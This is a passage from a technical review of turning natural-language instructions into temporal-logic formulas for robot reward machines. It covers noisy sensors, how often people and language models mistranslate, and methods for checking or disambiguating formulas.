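| F l | A robot that never arrived counts as successful | A real arrival may earn nothing |

A detector's accuracy can also be misleading when the thing it detects is rare. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, give the example of a robot in a grid of 108 cells, two of which have coffee machines. Its coffee sensor is right 99% of the time, both where there is coffee and where there isn't. If the sensor fires, the probability that there really is coffee is

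(0.99 × 2/108) / (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) ≈ 0.65.

There are 53 times as many cells without coffee as with it, so false alarms make up about a third of all detections.

### Keeping track of uncertain progress

Most work on reward machines assumes perfect labels. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways for an agent to estimate the machine's current state without perfect labels.

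The simplest approach is to treat each detector's best guess as the truth. One mistake can then put the machine in the wrong state for the rest of the run.

A more careful agent keeps a belief b(u), the probability that the machine is in state u, and updates it at every step:

bₜ(u) = Σ bₜ₋₁(u′) P(σ),

where the sum covers every earlier state u′ and set of propositions σ that would move the machine from u′ to u, and P(σ) is the probability the detector gives to σ. This looks sensible, but it treats each reading as independent of the others. Li and colleagues describe a mining robot that digs at a spot where it thinks there is a 30% chance of gold. After k digs at the same spot, its belief that it has found gold is 1 − 0.7ᵏ, which is 51% after two digs and 97% after ten. The true probability is still 30%, because the spot either has gold or doesn't.

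This update also can't use later evidence to correct an earlier belief. Suppose a robot in the dark thinks there is a 50% chance it is in the kitchen, then the lights come on and it sees it has been in the pantry all along. The machine for G ¬k has no transition out of its "violated" state, so the 50% belief that the robot has broken the rule can never fall.

The third method predicts the machine's state directly from the whole history of observations, typically with a recurrent network. Using the whole history lets it learn that digging ten times at one spot provides only one piece of evidence, and that seeing the pantry resolves earlier uncertainty.

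Li and colleagues tested the methods in four simulated environments. In the first, the agent had to fetch a package without running a red light, but its camera only faced forwards. The agent that trusted its best guess often reversed through the junction so that the light was out of view. In the second, the agent had to make sure that three kitchen chores were done before leaving the house. The agent with the independent updates often stayed in the foyer. Each chore had some chance of being done already, and the agent counted that chance again at every step until it was nearly certain that the chores were done. An idle agent that reports high confidence of success is therefore a warning sign.

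Predicting the state from the history worked in all four environments, and the agent did about as well as one with perfect labels. A recurrent agent that ignored the structure of the task made little progress. The detectors could be trained classifiers or, in one test, a general vision-language model.

Parac and colleagues faced a harder problem, because their agent had to learn the reward machine as well. Their method samples several plausible versions of each noisy trace, then looks for a small machine that explains most of them. It can leave some traces unexplained, which stops it from adding states to account for sensor errors. While acting, the agent keeps a belief over the machine's states, using the independent updates that Li and colleagues criticise.

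In the main experiments, usually only the sensor for the first required event was noisy. When 90% of its detections were correct, the agent did about as well as one with a correct handwritten machine. An earlier method that assumed perfect labels did much worse as soon as there was noise. When 80% were correct, the new method still solved most tasks but became less reliable on one that required visiting four places in order. In a separate test with sequences of different lengths, performance began to fall at four places and dropped sharply at five, because a detection error is more likely in a longer task.

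Keeping a belief was also safer than using a cut-off. With detections that were 80% reliable, a cut-off of 0.7 worked well, but a cut-off of 0.9 rejected every detection and the agent learned nothing. Surprisingly, when all the sensors in the coffee task were noisy, the learned machine did better than the correct handwritten one. With the handwritten machine, false detections of coffee and the office gradually raised the agent's belief that it had finished, which ended some episodes early. This belief rose more slowly with the learned machine.

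Parac and colleagues acknowledge that their updates overcount repeated evidence. In the coffee example, three identical readings from the same cell raise the belief from 65% to 96%. They report little practical effect, whereas Li and colleagues found serious failures. The results probably differ because Parac and colleagues mostly simulated sensors that misfire at random, while the mining robot was always wrong about the same cells. Real cameras make both kinds of error, so a test with only random noise is likely to be too optimistic.

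Both methods still need some reliable information during training. Parac and colleagues assume that the agent always knows whether an episode has ended in success, perhaps because a person is watching. Li and colleagues used 2,000 training episodes, labelled with the true propositions and machine states, for each of their three larger environments. Their best predictor is also specific to one reward machine, so a new instruction would need a new predictor.

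## How sentences are misread, by people and by models

A translator who knows LTL well can still write the wrong formula, because ordinary words such as "until" and "then" each allow several formulas. The table gives two readings for each of five common instructions. It uses the weak until, φ W ψ, which is short for (φ U ψ) ∨ G φ and doesn't require ψ ever to happen. In each row, the trace satisfies the first formula and violates the second.

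| Instruction | First formula | Second formula | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Go to the living room but avoid the kitchen" | ¬k U l | F l ∧ G ¬k | ∅, {l}, {k} |
| "No biscuits until the homework is done" | ¬biscuit W done | ¬biscuit U done | ∅, ∅, ∅ |
| "Go to the kitchen, then the living room" | F(k ∧ F l) | (¬l U k) ∧ F(k ∧ F l) | {l}, {k}, {l} |
| "Don't go into the kitchen or the pantry" | G ¬k ∨ G ¬p | G ¬k ∧ G ¬p | ∅, {k}, ∅ |
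| "Whenever the bell rings, go to the door" | G(bell → F door) | G(bell → X door) | {bell}, ∅, {door} |

Sometimes one reading is clearly better. Nearly everyone who says "don't go into the kitchen or the pantry" means to rule out both rooms, although the word "or" suggests ∨. In other cases, the speaker may not have thought about which reading they meant. Gopalan and colleagues translate "Go through the yellow or red room, and enter the blue room" as F((red ∨ yellow) ∧ F blue), which allows the robot to pass through both the yellow and red rooms on its way to the blue room.

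"Until" has a third reading, in which the first condition must stop when the second begins. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this reading with the LTL one, and also gives a version of the homework rule with a cookie. The requirement to stop makes sense for "keep the oven on until the bread is done", but not for the rule against eating a biscuit until homework is done, because the child would have to eat a biscuit the moment the homework was done. A translator therefore can't use one formula for every "until".

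"Whenever" doesn't specify how soon a response is due or how many are due. If two people order coffee and the robot brings one cup, the trace {order}, {order}, {cup} satisfies G(order → F cup), because the cup comes after both orders. One response is enough when a doorbell rings twice, but a café should bring a cup for each order.

### Two formulas in the 2018 table

The table of example commands in an author-hosted copy of the 2018 paper by Gopalan and colleagues gives ¬□R for "avoid the red room", which has the misplaced negation described earlier. The paper defines □ as "always", and the same table uses it that way for repeated tasks, so an unusual meaning of the box can't explain the error.

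The table doesn't show whether the training data had the same error. Gopalan and colleagues report that their real robot responded accurately to commands, including ones to avoid rooms, which suggests that the planner had the right formula. But even with the wrong formula, a robot that takes a direct route may avoid the red room by chance.

Another row in the table has a problem with "until". For "Scan for blocks and insert any found into bin", the formula is

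G((S U ¬A) ∧ F A),

where S means that the robot has scanned the table and A means that all the blocks are in the bin. S U ¬A requires ¬A to happen eventually, and the G applies this requirement at every step. In ordinary LTL, the formula can therefore be true only if new blocks keep turning up forever. If people stop putting blocks on the table, a robot that has binned every one of them still violates it. Replacing U with W would fix this. The paper uses GLTL, whose operators expire, so the requirement doesn't last forever there, but a robot with an empty table can still fail through no fault of its own.

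### How often people get LTL wrong

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began studying misunderstandings of LTL after two of them attended a talk on robot planning. The speaker made a mistake while introducing LTL, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed, although some of the audience knew LTL.

The surveys ran in four rounds over two years. The students all came from one applied logic course at a US university. The researchers surveyed in round 3 had all used or studied LTL before, and 22 of the 29 worked at least partly in formal methods.

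| Round | Participants | Wrong when reading LTL | Wrong when writing LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2020) | 90 students | Used to develop questions | Used to develop questions |
| 2 (2021) | 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 3 (2021) | 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 4 (2022) | 11 students | 24% | 47% |

In round 1, the students wrote questions for each other, and a program favoured the ones that produced disagreement. This helped the researchers find difficulties that experts might overlook. Later rounds used the most revealing questions, which were about a panel with red, green and blue lights or a locomotive with an engine, a door and a headlight. The students explained formulas in English ("reading"), wrote formulas for English sentences ("writing"), and judged whether particular traces satisfied a formula. In round 4, they explained their reasoning aloud, which made it easier to distinguish slips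 from misconceptions.

Two of the researchers sorted the wrong answers into eleven categories. In a final test on 28 formulas, their agreement (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect) was 0.91. One category covers formulas that are correct for a reasonable but unintended reading of the sentence. For example, some people took "Blue will turn on" to mean that the blue light is off now and comes on later, when the question-writers meant only F blue. Round 2 had 18 such answers, about one in eight of the wrong formulas. Round 3 had only one, after the researchers had reworded some questions. Ambiguous English was a minor cause of the errors in this survey. Most people who wrote a wrong formula had misunderstood the logic or made a slip in using it.

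The gap between reading and writing is harder to interpret, because the two parts used different questions and an English answer can be correct without showing much understanding. Someone who explains red U green as "red is on until green is on" has only replaced the symbols with words, so the reading scores may overstate understanding. A correct formula can also hide a misunderstanding. Some people wrote (x U y) ∧ F y, which is equivalent to x U y but suggests they thought U was weak.

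### The main errors

The most common writing error was a missing G. It appeared in 47 answers in round 2, 7 in round 3 and 10 in round 4, and every question produced at least one example. One question asked for a formula requiring that, each time the red light is on, the blue light is on at the same step or a later one. The answer is

G(red → F blue).

Without the G, the formula applies only to the first step. The trace ∅, {red}, ∅ satisfies red → F blue because the red light is off at the start. If the doorbell formula had the same mistake, a robot trained on it would have to answer the bell only if it rang at step 0. People also made the opposite error, treating a formula without G as a permanent rule.

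People confused weak and strong "until" mostly when they had to interpret a formula. About half the students in round 2 and 9 of the 11 in round 4 wrongly thought that red U blue could be true if red stayed on forever and blue never came on. Two of the researchers made the same mistake.

People also applied conditions at the wrong time. Some wrote x ∧ y for "x and then y", which makes both true at once, instead of x ∧ X y. Others put a later event outside the "until" it depended on. Suppose somebody tells a robot, "Wait in the hall until the bell rings, then call me." These two formulas look similar:

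hall U (bell ∧ F call)

(hall U bell) ∧ F call

On the trace {hall, call}, {hall}, {bell}, the robot calls once, before the bell. The first formula is false and the second is true.

A subtler error caught experts as well. For "The Red light is on in exactly one state", four answers from the researchers treated F as if it referred to the first time something happens. A typical answer was

F(red ∧ X G ¬red).

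This formula requires some red step with no red after it but doesn't limit the red steps before it, so the sequence {red}, ∅, {red}, ∅ satisfies it. The correct formula is ¬red U (red ∧ X G ¬red). Greenman and colleagues found the same assumption in a published robotics paper and in talks. Under the wrong formula, a robot told to enter the nursery exactly once could enter ten times, as long as it eventually stopped.

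Replacing the symbols with English words can make things worse. The students in round 2 used a language called Electrum, which wrote the operator X as "after". Some wrote "Red after (not Red)", as if "after" joined two events as it does in English. Electrum treated the space before "after" as an "and", so it accepted the formula but gave it a different meaning. Later versions of the course used "next_state" instead. The maintainers of Alloy, the modelling tool that Electrum extends, agreed to stop treating such spaces as "and".

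All of these results come from short formulas about three on-off features, and the participants had no real system to test their answers on. They might have caught some mistakes with a tool that showed example traces. On the other hand, real tasks need longer formulas.

### Finite runs add new mistakes

Greenman, Prasad and colleagues extended the work to LTLf, the version most relevant to errands that end, in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*. They surveyed two groups of UK students who had recently studied LTLf, and 24 people connected with a research symposium on finite-trace logics. The students got 21% and 25% of the written formulas wrong, and the symposium group got 34% wrong. The higher error rate doesn't mean that experts know less than students, because the students had just had a lecture and a related homework exercise, while many of the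 experts answered in 15 minutes at the symposium, and each expert saw only some of the questions.

The new errors often concerned the end of the trace. One question asked people to describe

G(red → X(¬red ∧ X red)).

Seven answers described a blinking light, and some added that the trace must have at least three steps. But no finite trace with a red step can satisfy the formula, because each red step requires the light to be red again two steps later. The red light must therefore stay off throughout. An agent trained on this formula in finite episodes would learn to leave the light off, although the designer wanted it to blink.

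The weak next operator N avoids that problem but can allow too much. One question described a blue light that starts on, is off at the second step and keeps alternating from there. Some people wrote

blue ∧ G(blue → N(¬blue ∧ N blue)).

A trace with a single blue step satisfies this formula, although the sentence describes at least two steps. Nine answers contained this error. The same formula with X in place of N is correct on infinite traces.

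The "exactly once" mistake appeared again in 24 answers from 14 people, who often made it in both their finite and infinite versions. In an undergraduate embedded systems course, where students had little or no previous experience with LTL, about two thirds of the formulas they wrote were wrong. Some beginners thought X X X blue meant that blue stays on for the next three steps, but it only requires blue at the third.

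*A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes an online tutor built from these findings. By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions, 23% of them incorrectly. A missing or assumed G accounted for 29% of the errors, the largest share. This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the tutor generates its wrong options from the list of known misconceptions and asks more questions about the ones a learner seems to have. Some of its English is also hard to follow. It translates F(n → G z) as "Eventually, globally, z holds is necessary for n holds", which could mislead someone who understands the formula.

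### What models get wrong

Newcomb and Ochoa tested six language models on 15 software requirements and recorded why each incorrect formula was wrong. About 115 of the 450 formulas were wrong, and some had more than one error.

| Error | Count |
|---|---|
| Part of the requirement missing | 32 |
| Badly formed proposition | 29 |
| Formula can be true when the requirement is violated | 23 |
| Expected temporal operator missing | 18 |
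| Proposition defined but not used | 12 |
| Proposition written in the negative | 8 |
| Implication that the requirement didn't contain | 7 |
| Operator used incorrectly | 6 |
| Invalid syntax | 2 |

Two requirements produced about two fifths of the wrong formulas, so the counts depend heavily on which sentences the researchers chose. One states that a manual override is allowed except under two conditions, which we can call e and h. The models often wrote something like this formula from GPT 5-mini:

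G((a ∧ ¬e ∧ ¬h) → X p),

where a means that an automatic mode is active and p means that the override is permitted. The formula specifies when the system must permit the override but never forbids it. If e is true, the left side of the implication is false and the whole implication is automatically true, so the system can permit the override at exactly the wrong time. Adding G((e ∨ h) → ¬p) would express the prohibition. A household version would be "You may use the kitchen, except when the floor is wet". A robot given only the permission could still cross the wet floor.

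The other difficult requirement is that only the person who started a call can talk and other users can only listen. Many formulas covered the speaker or the listeners but not both. This probably accounts for many of the 32 cases of missing content, although Newcomb and Ochoa don't give counts by requirement.

Sentences that looked difficult weren't always difficult for the models. Newcomb and Ochoa rated one requirement as hard because it combined an "until" with several stopping conditions, yet the models got it right in all 30 attempts. Its wording made the structure explicit. The requirements about permissions and exceptions were shorter but left more for the models to work out.

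Badly formed propositions matter even when the formula around them is right. Some models defined "connection successful" and "connection unsuccessful" separately instead of negating the first. A robot would then have two detectors, which might both return true. Other models packed several conditions into one proposition. But some entries in the table, such as unused propositions, are faults of style that wouldn't change an agent's behaviour.

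*Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o on 112 requirements for two spacecraft systems. Without solved examples, the model translated 49 (44%) correctly. GPT-4o is old, and current models do much better on other benchmarks, so the kinds of mistakes it made are more informative than the number. It found 98.5% of the required propositions but mostly went wrong in combining them. Timing errors and lost nesting each made up nearly half of its mistakes.

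Accuracy rose to 88% when the same model built a tree of the sentence's structure, which a fixed program then checked and converted to LTL. This supports the view that composition was the main difficulty. It is also consistent with the many proposition errors that Newcomb and Ochoa found, because they also judged how well the models had defined the propositions, while Ma and colleagues counted only whether the expected ones were present.

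In one of the paper's two main examples, the requirement says that in a certain mode the output "will be set" to one of four values. GPT-4o required this immediately:

G(mode → (v₁ ∨ v₂ ∨ v₃ ∨ v₄)).

The reference formula has an F ("eventually") before each value, because the computer may need time to choose. An engineer might know that, but a reader couldn't tell it from the sentence alone. The formula is also very permissive, since it allows the output to be set long after the mode has ended.

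The other example is about "unless". In dual mode (d), the system must use a weighted average (w) unless it switches to a single module (s) or GPS returns (g). The reference and GPT-4o's formula are:

Reference: G(d → (w U (s ∨ g)))

GPT-4o: G((d ∧ ¬s ∧ ¬g) → w)

Ma and colleagues count the second formula as wrong because it lacks the "until". But suppose both modules keep working, GPS never returns, and the system uses the correct average at every step. The system has met the requirement, yet it violates the reference formula, because U requires s or g to happen eventually. GPT-4o's formula holds on this trace. If dual mode can end only through s or g, GPT-4o's formula is equivalent to the reference with W in place of U, which is arguably the right translation. The experts who wrote the reference seem to have made the same mistake about "until" as the students in the 2022 survey.

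Even after the improvements, Ma and colleagues' system handled vague timing poorly. It translated "as soon as possible" as F, which allows any delay, while the experts wanted X. Whether X is better depends on the length of a step. If the controller takes 1,000 steps a second, X gives it a millisecond to respond, which may be impossible.

### Do people and models share the same weaknesses?

People and models make some similar errors. People often leave out G, and GPT-4o left out F where its reference had one. In both cases, the English can leave the timing unstated. For example, a speaker giving a standing order rarely adds "and this applies at every step". People and models also write formulas that are too weak, such as F(red ∧ X G ¬red) for "exactly once" and the override formula with no prohibition.

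Other errors match less well between people and models. Models often dropped part of a long requirement or invented poor propositions, but the people in the surveys had little chance to do either, because their sentences were short and the lights supplied the propositions. People's most distinctive error when interpreting formulas was treating U as weak, which neither study of models tested directly. When GPT-4o handled "unless" differently from the experts, its version was probably better.

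One explanation for the similarities is that English leaves out the same information for every reader. Another is that models learned some of their habits from formulas people wrote, including wrong ones like those in the 2018 table. The evidence doesn't show which explanation is right, or even that the error patterns are alike, because the studies used different sentences and categories. Newcomb and Ochoa's "missing logic" category, for example, could cover several entries in the 2022 code book.

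A better comparison would give models the survey questions and sort their answers with the same code book. The researchers have published both, so this would take little work, although models may already have seen the questions in training. Giving both people and models new sentences of the same kind would avoid that problem.

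## Checking a formula before training on it

A formula can be corrected before training by editing one line, but once an agent has been trained on it, the agent has to be trained again. A program can rule out some bad formulas, but only someone who knows what the instruction meant can tell whether a plausible formula is the right one.

### What a program can check

| Check | Question | Formula that fails |
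|---|---|---|
| Parsing | Does it follow the grammar? | F l ∧ G |
| Satisfiability | Can any trace satisfy it? | F k ∧ G ¬k |
| Non-triviality | Can any trace violate it? | F l ∨ G ¬l |
| Consistency | Can one trace satisfy it and every other rule? | F l ∧ G ¬k, if another rule is F k |

Parsing comes first because the other checks need a complete formula. When a formula doesn't parse, Andresel and colleagues send the parser's error message to the language model and ask it to try again.

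To check satisfiability, a program builds the formula's automaton and looks for a trace that the automaton accepts. To check non-triviality, it does the same for the formula's negation. The program has to use the same kind of trace as training. For instance, a robot that stays in the living room forever satisfies G X l on an infinite trace, but no finite trace satisfies it, because X l is false at the last step.

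Some satisfiable formulas can be true only if their trigger never occurs. On finite traces, the blinking-light formula from the survey of finite-trace logic, G(red → X(¬red ∧ X red)), is true only if red never occurs. A designer can detect this by adding F red to the formula and checking whether the result is still satisfiable. No finite trace satisfies the combined formula.

A consistency check joins all the rules with ∧ and tests whether the result is satisfiable. It tests them together because rules can conflict even when every pair is compatible. Suppose a robot has to fetch some cups (F cups), the cups are only in the kitchen (G(cups → k)), and it must never enter the kitchen (G ¬k). Any two of these rules can hold on the same trace, but not all three. Andresel and colleagues use a solver that returns an unsatisfiable core, a small set of conflicting parts. The core could leave out an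 unrelated fourth rule, such as one about locking the front door. A conflict may mean that the person gave incompatible orders or the translator got one of them wrong.

C, the kitchen formula with the misplaced negation (F l ∧ ¬G k), passes all four checks. It also passes the consistency check in the table, which the correct formula A fails, because C allows a robot to visit the kitchen first and the living room second. A formula that is too weak can therefore hide a real conflict. The check also can't detect that a task is impossible in a particular building. If the only way into the living room is through the kitchen, A is still satisfiable as a formula, and finding the problem requires a map.

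### How many errors these checks catch

*NeuroNL2LTL* describes a translator built around the first three checks. A fine-tuned language model with 3 billion parameters receives a requirement, a label for its domain and a description of each proposition. It rewrites the requirement in formulaic English, such as "always, if p, then eventually q", and a fixed program converts this to LTL, in this case G(p → F q). The Spot library then checks satisfiability and non-triviality. If any check fails, a repair module tries small edits, such as adding a missing bracket. A neural network attempts the harder repairs, and the system rejects any formula it still can't fix.

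The same checks provide a training signal. After ordinary training on pairs of requirements and translations, the model goes through a stage of reinforcement learning with the reward

R = α · [parses] + β · [satisfiable and non-trivial] − γ · (cost of repairs),

where each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Nothing in this reward depends on the requirement, so a model that answered every sentence with "eventually, p" would earn the maximum. It nevertheless helped. Without this stage, the share of translations equivalent to the reference formula was 18.2%, compared with 27.8% for the full system. The earlier training on correct pairs presumably kept the model from drifting towards empty answers.

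On the test set, 93.7% of the outputs were well formed. Of those, 96.8% were satisfiable, and 95.4% of the satisfiable ones were non-trivial. About 86% of all outputs therefore passed every check, but only 27.8% were correct translations.

| Type of error | Share of errors | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't parse | 8.7% | Yes |
| Unsatisfiable | 12.3% | Yes |
| Always true | 7.4% | Yes |
| Satisfiable, non-trivial and wrong | 71.6% | No |

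The checks caught 28.4% of the errors. The paper's pass rates imply that the system rejected about 14% of its outputs, but its error table implies about 20%. With either figure, only about one in three of the formulas that passed was right.

The researchers sorted 100 of the uncaught errors by hand. In 41%, the model got the logical scope wrong, for example by writing (p U q) → r instead of p U (q → r). The trace {p}, {q} violates the first formula and satisfies the second. Another 28% had the wrong temporal operator, usually a confusion between strong "until", weak "until" and the related operator "release". Most of the rest involved propositions that were wrong, missing, invented or unsuited to the context.

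About 10.5% of outputs needed repair, and the repair module made 87.3% of these pass the checks. But only 18.4% of the repaired formulas were equivalent to the reference, compared with 29.1% of formulas that needed no repair. A tool should therefore tell the user when it has repaired a formula.

The 27.8% isn't comparable with the scores above 90% on short robot commands, because these requirements come from 13 fields, including aerospace and medical devices, and their formulas have up to 22 levels of nesting. The language models in the comparison are also old, so the best score among them, 15.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with five solved examples, is weak evidence about current models. The lesson about the checks should apply to newer models better than the score does, because a stronger translator will presumably make fewer errors that a parser or solver can catch, and most of the remaining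 errors will be ones these checks miss.

### Translating the formula back into English

Most people can't read LTL, so a tool can translate the formula back into English for them to check. Ye and Yin (2026) built such a tool for signal temporal logic (STL) in *Feedback Makes Perfect*. In one example, the user asks for a projector blind to remain closed for the next five minutes. The translator writes F_[0,300] closed, and the tool reports that the blind "is closed at some point within the next 300 seconds". The user objects, and the translator changes F to G.

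They tested the loop on 500 requirements written by experts. The strongest model, Qwen3.8-Max, got 88.6% right on its first attempt and 99.2% after feedback, with an average of 0.19 corrections per requirement. In a separate comparison, the same model reached 99.5% with specific corrections but 89.9% when told only that its formula was wrong. Two weaker models gained the most, about 30 points each, with Qwen2.5-7B rising from 45.2% to 76.0%. But the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, rose only from 6.8% to 7.8%, apparently because it couldn't use the corrections. Some of the improvement came from information the translator couldn't have had at first, because 43 of the 500 requirements left out something essential, such as a time limit.

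In this experiment, however, another language model played the user. Ye and Yin found that it agreed with experts in 398 of 400 cases when it compared the requirement with a back-translation, and in about 93% to 94% when it compared the requirement with the formula directly. Experts also reviewed 634 formulas that the system had accepted and found five wrong. Real users accepted a formula in 202 of 280 sessions, but this acceptance rate does not measure whether the formulas were correct.

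The English has to make the scope of each operator clear. The rules printed in *NeuroNL2LTL* for its intermediate English have no brackets, so G(p ∧ q) and (G p) ∧ q both become "always, p and q". (The program presumably marks the grouping, since the paper reports that 15 million formulas survived conversion to English and back.) A literal translation of ¬G k is "not always in the kitchen", which a hurried reader could mistake for a prohibition. "Outside the kitchen at least once" makes the mistake easier to see. A back-translation can also repeat an ambiguity. "Stay out of the kitchen until you reach the living room" is accurate for B, but somebody who meant A might accept it without considering what happens after that.

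*nl2spec* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) shows the user a list of sub-translations, each pairing a phrase from the sentence with the fragment of the formula it produced. The user can add, edit or delete pairs, and the language model then translates the whole sentence again with the corrected list in its prompt. For "Whenever a holds, b must hold in the next two steps", the tool wrote G(a → X X b), which requires b exactly two steps later. The expert who wrote the sentence meant G(a → (b ∨ X b)), which requires b either immediately or one step later. Changing the fragment for the second half of the sentence to b ∨ X b produced the intended formula. Many readers would have chosen a third meaning, with b true at both of the next two steps.

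Five experts supplied 36 deliberately difficult sentences. The tool, using Codex, a 2022 model, translated 16 of them correctly at first and 31 after up to three rounds of editing. Cosler and colleagues made the edits themselves, knowing which formula each expert had in mind. A user who doesn't know LTL couldn't have written b ∨ X b, so the result shows what an informed editor can achieve.

### Can people check a formula by reading it?

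Papers on formal specifications often describe them as easy for humans to interpret. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim. None had tested the claim on anyone except the paper's own authors.

In one test, 62 people each judged 30 cases from a game of capture the flag on a grid. Each case showed a starting position and an STL formula that restricted the blue team's plans. Participants had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the formula would win, some of those plans could lose, or no plan could satisfy it. Before starting, everyone learned the rules and notation and practised with feedback.

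Average accuracy was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Guessing at random among the three answers would have scored about 33%, but approving every formula would have scored about 50%, because half the formulas in the pool guaranteed a win.

People approved formulas more often than they rejected them, even when the formula allowed a loss. This bias is dangerous in a safety check because it lets bad formulas through. Siu and colleagues suggest that some participants stopped after finding one winning plan, when they needed to consider all the plans the formula allowed.

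Participants were only slightly more confident when they were right (Cohen's d = 0.09, where 0.2 counts as small), so their confidence was almost no guide to correctness. The 13 who knew formal methods had high confidence, which didn't differ significantly between right and wrong answers. They were somewhat more accurate on average, but their accuracy varied widely.

The formulas appeared as raw symbols, as indented English text and as a decision tree. Participants preferred the text, but the format had no significant effect on accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols can't have been the only difficulty.

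The study's design limits what we can conclude about translated instructions. Participants had to work out the consequences of a formula in a game they had just learned, and never compared a formula with a sentence. Their task was harder than judging whether a formula says what they meant, which may explain why English text didn't help here but seemed to help Ye and Yin's users, who only had to recognise their own intention. The test also used STL, whose time intervals add details that LTL formulas lack, and 13 people are too few to say much about experts. Even so, the study is a strong reason not to treat a person's approval of a formula as proof that it is right.

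Judging a single run may be easier. Siu and colleagues reanalysed survey data from Greenman's group, in which people decided whether particular traces satisfied LTL formulas, and found higher accuracy than in their own experiment. But those participants knew LTL and had only two answers to choose from, so the results aren't directly comparable. They too were worse at spotting a mismatch than a match. Siu and colleagues recommend showing example runs alongside a specification and letting people choose between several specifications instead of approving one.

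A satisfiability solver can return an example trace that satisfies the formula, but the example may not help a person choose between candidate formulas. For the kitchen order, the solver might return ∅, {l}, the direct trip from the hall to the living room. That trace satisfies A, B and C, so approving it doesn't show which one is right.

### Comparing translations and deciding when to ask

To find useful examples, a tool needs more than one candidate formula. The simplest way to get several is to ask the language model to translate the instruction several times. Cosler and colleagues do this and use the number of votes for each translation as a confidence score. The tool should group semantically equivalent answers before counting.

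Disagreement among a model's translations of an instruction is a reason to ask the person what they meant, but agreement doesn't prove much. For some of Newcomb and Ochoa's software requirements, all five of a model's attempts were wrong, so voting among them could not have produced the right answer.

ConformalNL2LTL, a system by Sundarsingh and colleagues, uses a statistical method called conformal prediction to determine how much disagreement justifies asking a question. It builds the formula one symbol at a time. For each symbol, it queries a language model ten times and records how often each valid answer appears.

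Before use, the system needs calibration tasks with known formulas. It goes through each formula step by step, noting what share of the answers was correct. Two language models take part, and the task's score is

r = 1 − (the lowest share of correct answers at any step, from either model).

A high score means at least one model rarely gave the right answer at some step. With 200 calibration tasks and a target success rate of 95%, the cut-off q is the 191st smallest score, because 201 × 0.95 rounds up to 191.

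For a new sentence, the system keeps every answer whose share is at least 1 − q. Suppose q = 0.7 and the translation of the kitchen order has reached "F l ∧". If the main model returns G six times and ¬ four times, the system keeps both, because their shares of 0.6 and 0.4 exceed 0.3. It then queries the second model and keeps only the answers on both models' lists. If one answer remains, the system uses it. If several remain, the user chooses one, or stops the translation if none is right. If the main model had returned G eight times and ¬ twice, only G would have remained, and the system would have used it without querying the second model or asking the user.

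The guarantee requires the new task to come from the same source as the calibration tasks, which makes its score equally likely to have any rank among the 201 scores. The probability that it is no higher than the 191st smallest calibration score is therefore at least 191/201, or just over 95%. When the score is within that limit, the right answer is on the list at every step, and the final formula is correct as long as the user picks the right answer whenever asked.

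This needs several assumptions:

- The new tasks and the calibration tasks are independent draws from the same distribution.
- The user always recognises the right symbol, which in practice requires some knowledge of LTL.
- The number of queries and the threshold for merging similar answers stay the same after calibration.

The guarantee is also an average over tasks, so one type of sentence could have a much higher error rate. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) points out that standard conformal prediction only ensures that the right formula is probably in a set, and doesn't control the chance that an accepted translation is wrong. Sundarsingh and colleagues narrow the set to a single formula by assuming a reliable user. Even then, the error rate can be higher among translations accepted without asking the user a question. If 30% of tasks lead to a question and 5% of all translations are wrong, all the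 errors could be in the other 70%, where the error rate would be about 7%.

Sundarsingh and colleagues tested the system on robot tasks with GPT-4o and DeepSeek v3, both now old. The main model's most frequent answer was the right formula 87.4% of the time.

| Target | Success, familiar tasks | Tasks needing user's help | Success, new kinds of task | Tasks needing user's help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
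| 95% | 94.4% | 0% | 79.5% | 3.5% |
| 97% | 96.8% | 2.5% | 80.5% | 4% |
| 99% | 99.2% | 4% | 84.5% | 6% |

On familiar tasks, the success rates were close to the targets. The second model greatly reduced the need for the user's help, which was required in 30% to 36.5% of tasks without it. The new kinds of task, such as relaying messages and answering people's questions, violated the first assumption. Failures at the 99% target rose from under 1% to 15.5%, but the share of tasks in which the system asked for help rose only from 4% to 6%. A user therefore can't rely on more frequent requests for help as a warning that the guarantee no longer applies.

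Ambiguity causes a related problem. One test instruction tells a robot to avoid a region until it reaches a street "while" making a delivery. Sundarsingh and colleagues note that two different formulas fit this instruction, but they counted only one as correct. If the person who labelled the calibration tasks reads such sentences differently from the user, the guarantee applies to the labeller's reading instead of the user's. A model that always translates the kitchen order as A will look completely certain, even when the speaker meant B.

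### Settling the kitchen order with two questions

A person can often judge whether a trace is acceptable without knowing any logic. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, use this to find a formula from labelled traces. Their program keeps a large set of candidate formulas, picks two, finds a trace on which they disagree and asks whether that trace is acceptable. Each answer eliminates every candidate that classifies the trace differently. If no trace distinguishes the two formulas, they are equivalent and the program drops one without asking.

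The program identified all 36 target formulas, from up to 5.1 million candidates, when it compared every candidate that remained. Starting from ten labelled traces, it needed an average of 6.2 more questions, or 2.5 when it considered only traces that were possible in a particular environment. But the teacher was simulated and never made a mistake. A person who mislabelled one trace could permanently eliminate the right formula.

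A translator reduces the work by supplying a few candidate formulas. For the kitchen order, they are A (F l ∧ G ¬k), B (¬k U l) and C (F l ∧ ¬G k).

We can find the shortest useful traces by checking traces in order of length, assuming that the rooms don't overlap. All three formulas agree on every one-step trace. With two steps, they disagree only on {l} followed by {k} and on {k} followed by {l}.

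The second of these would make a poor question. The robot starts in the kitchen, so most people would approve of its leaving, for a reason that has nothing to do with the difference between the formulas. The robot in our example starts in the hall, so we should consider only traces that begin with ∅. The shortest ones that distinguish the formulas then have three steps, and of the nine possibilities only two do so:

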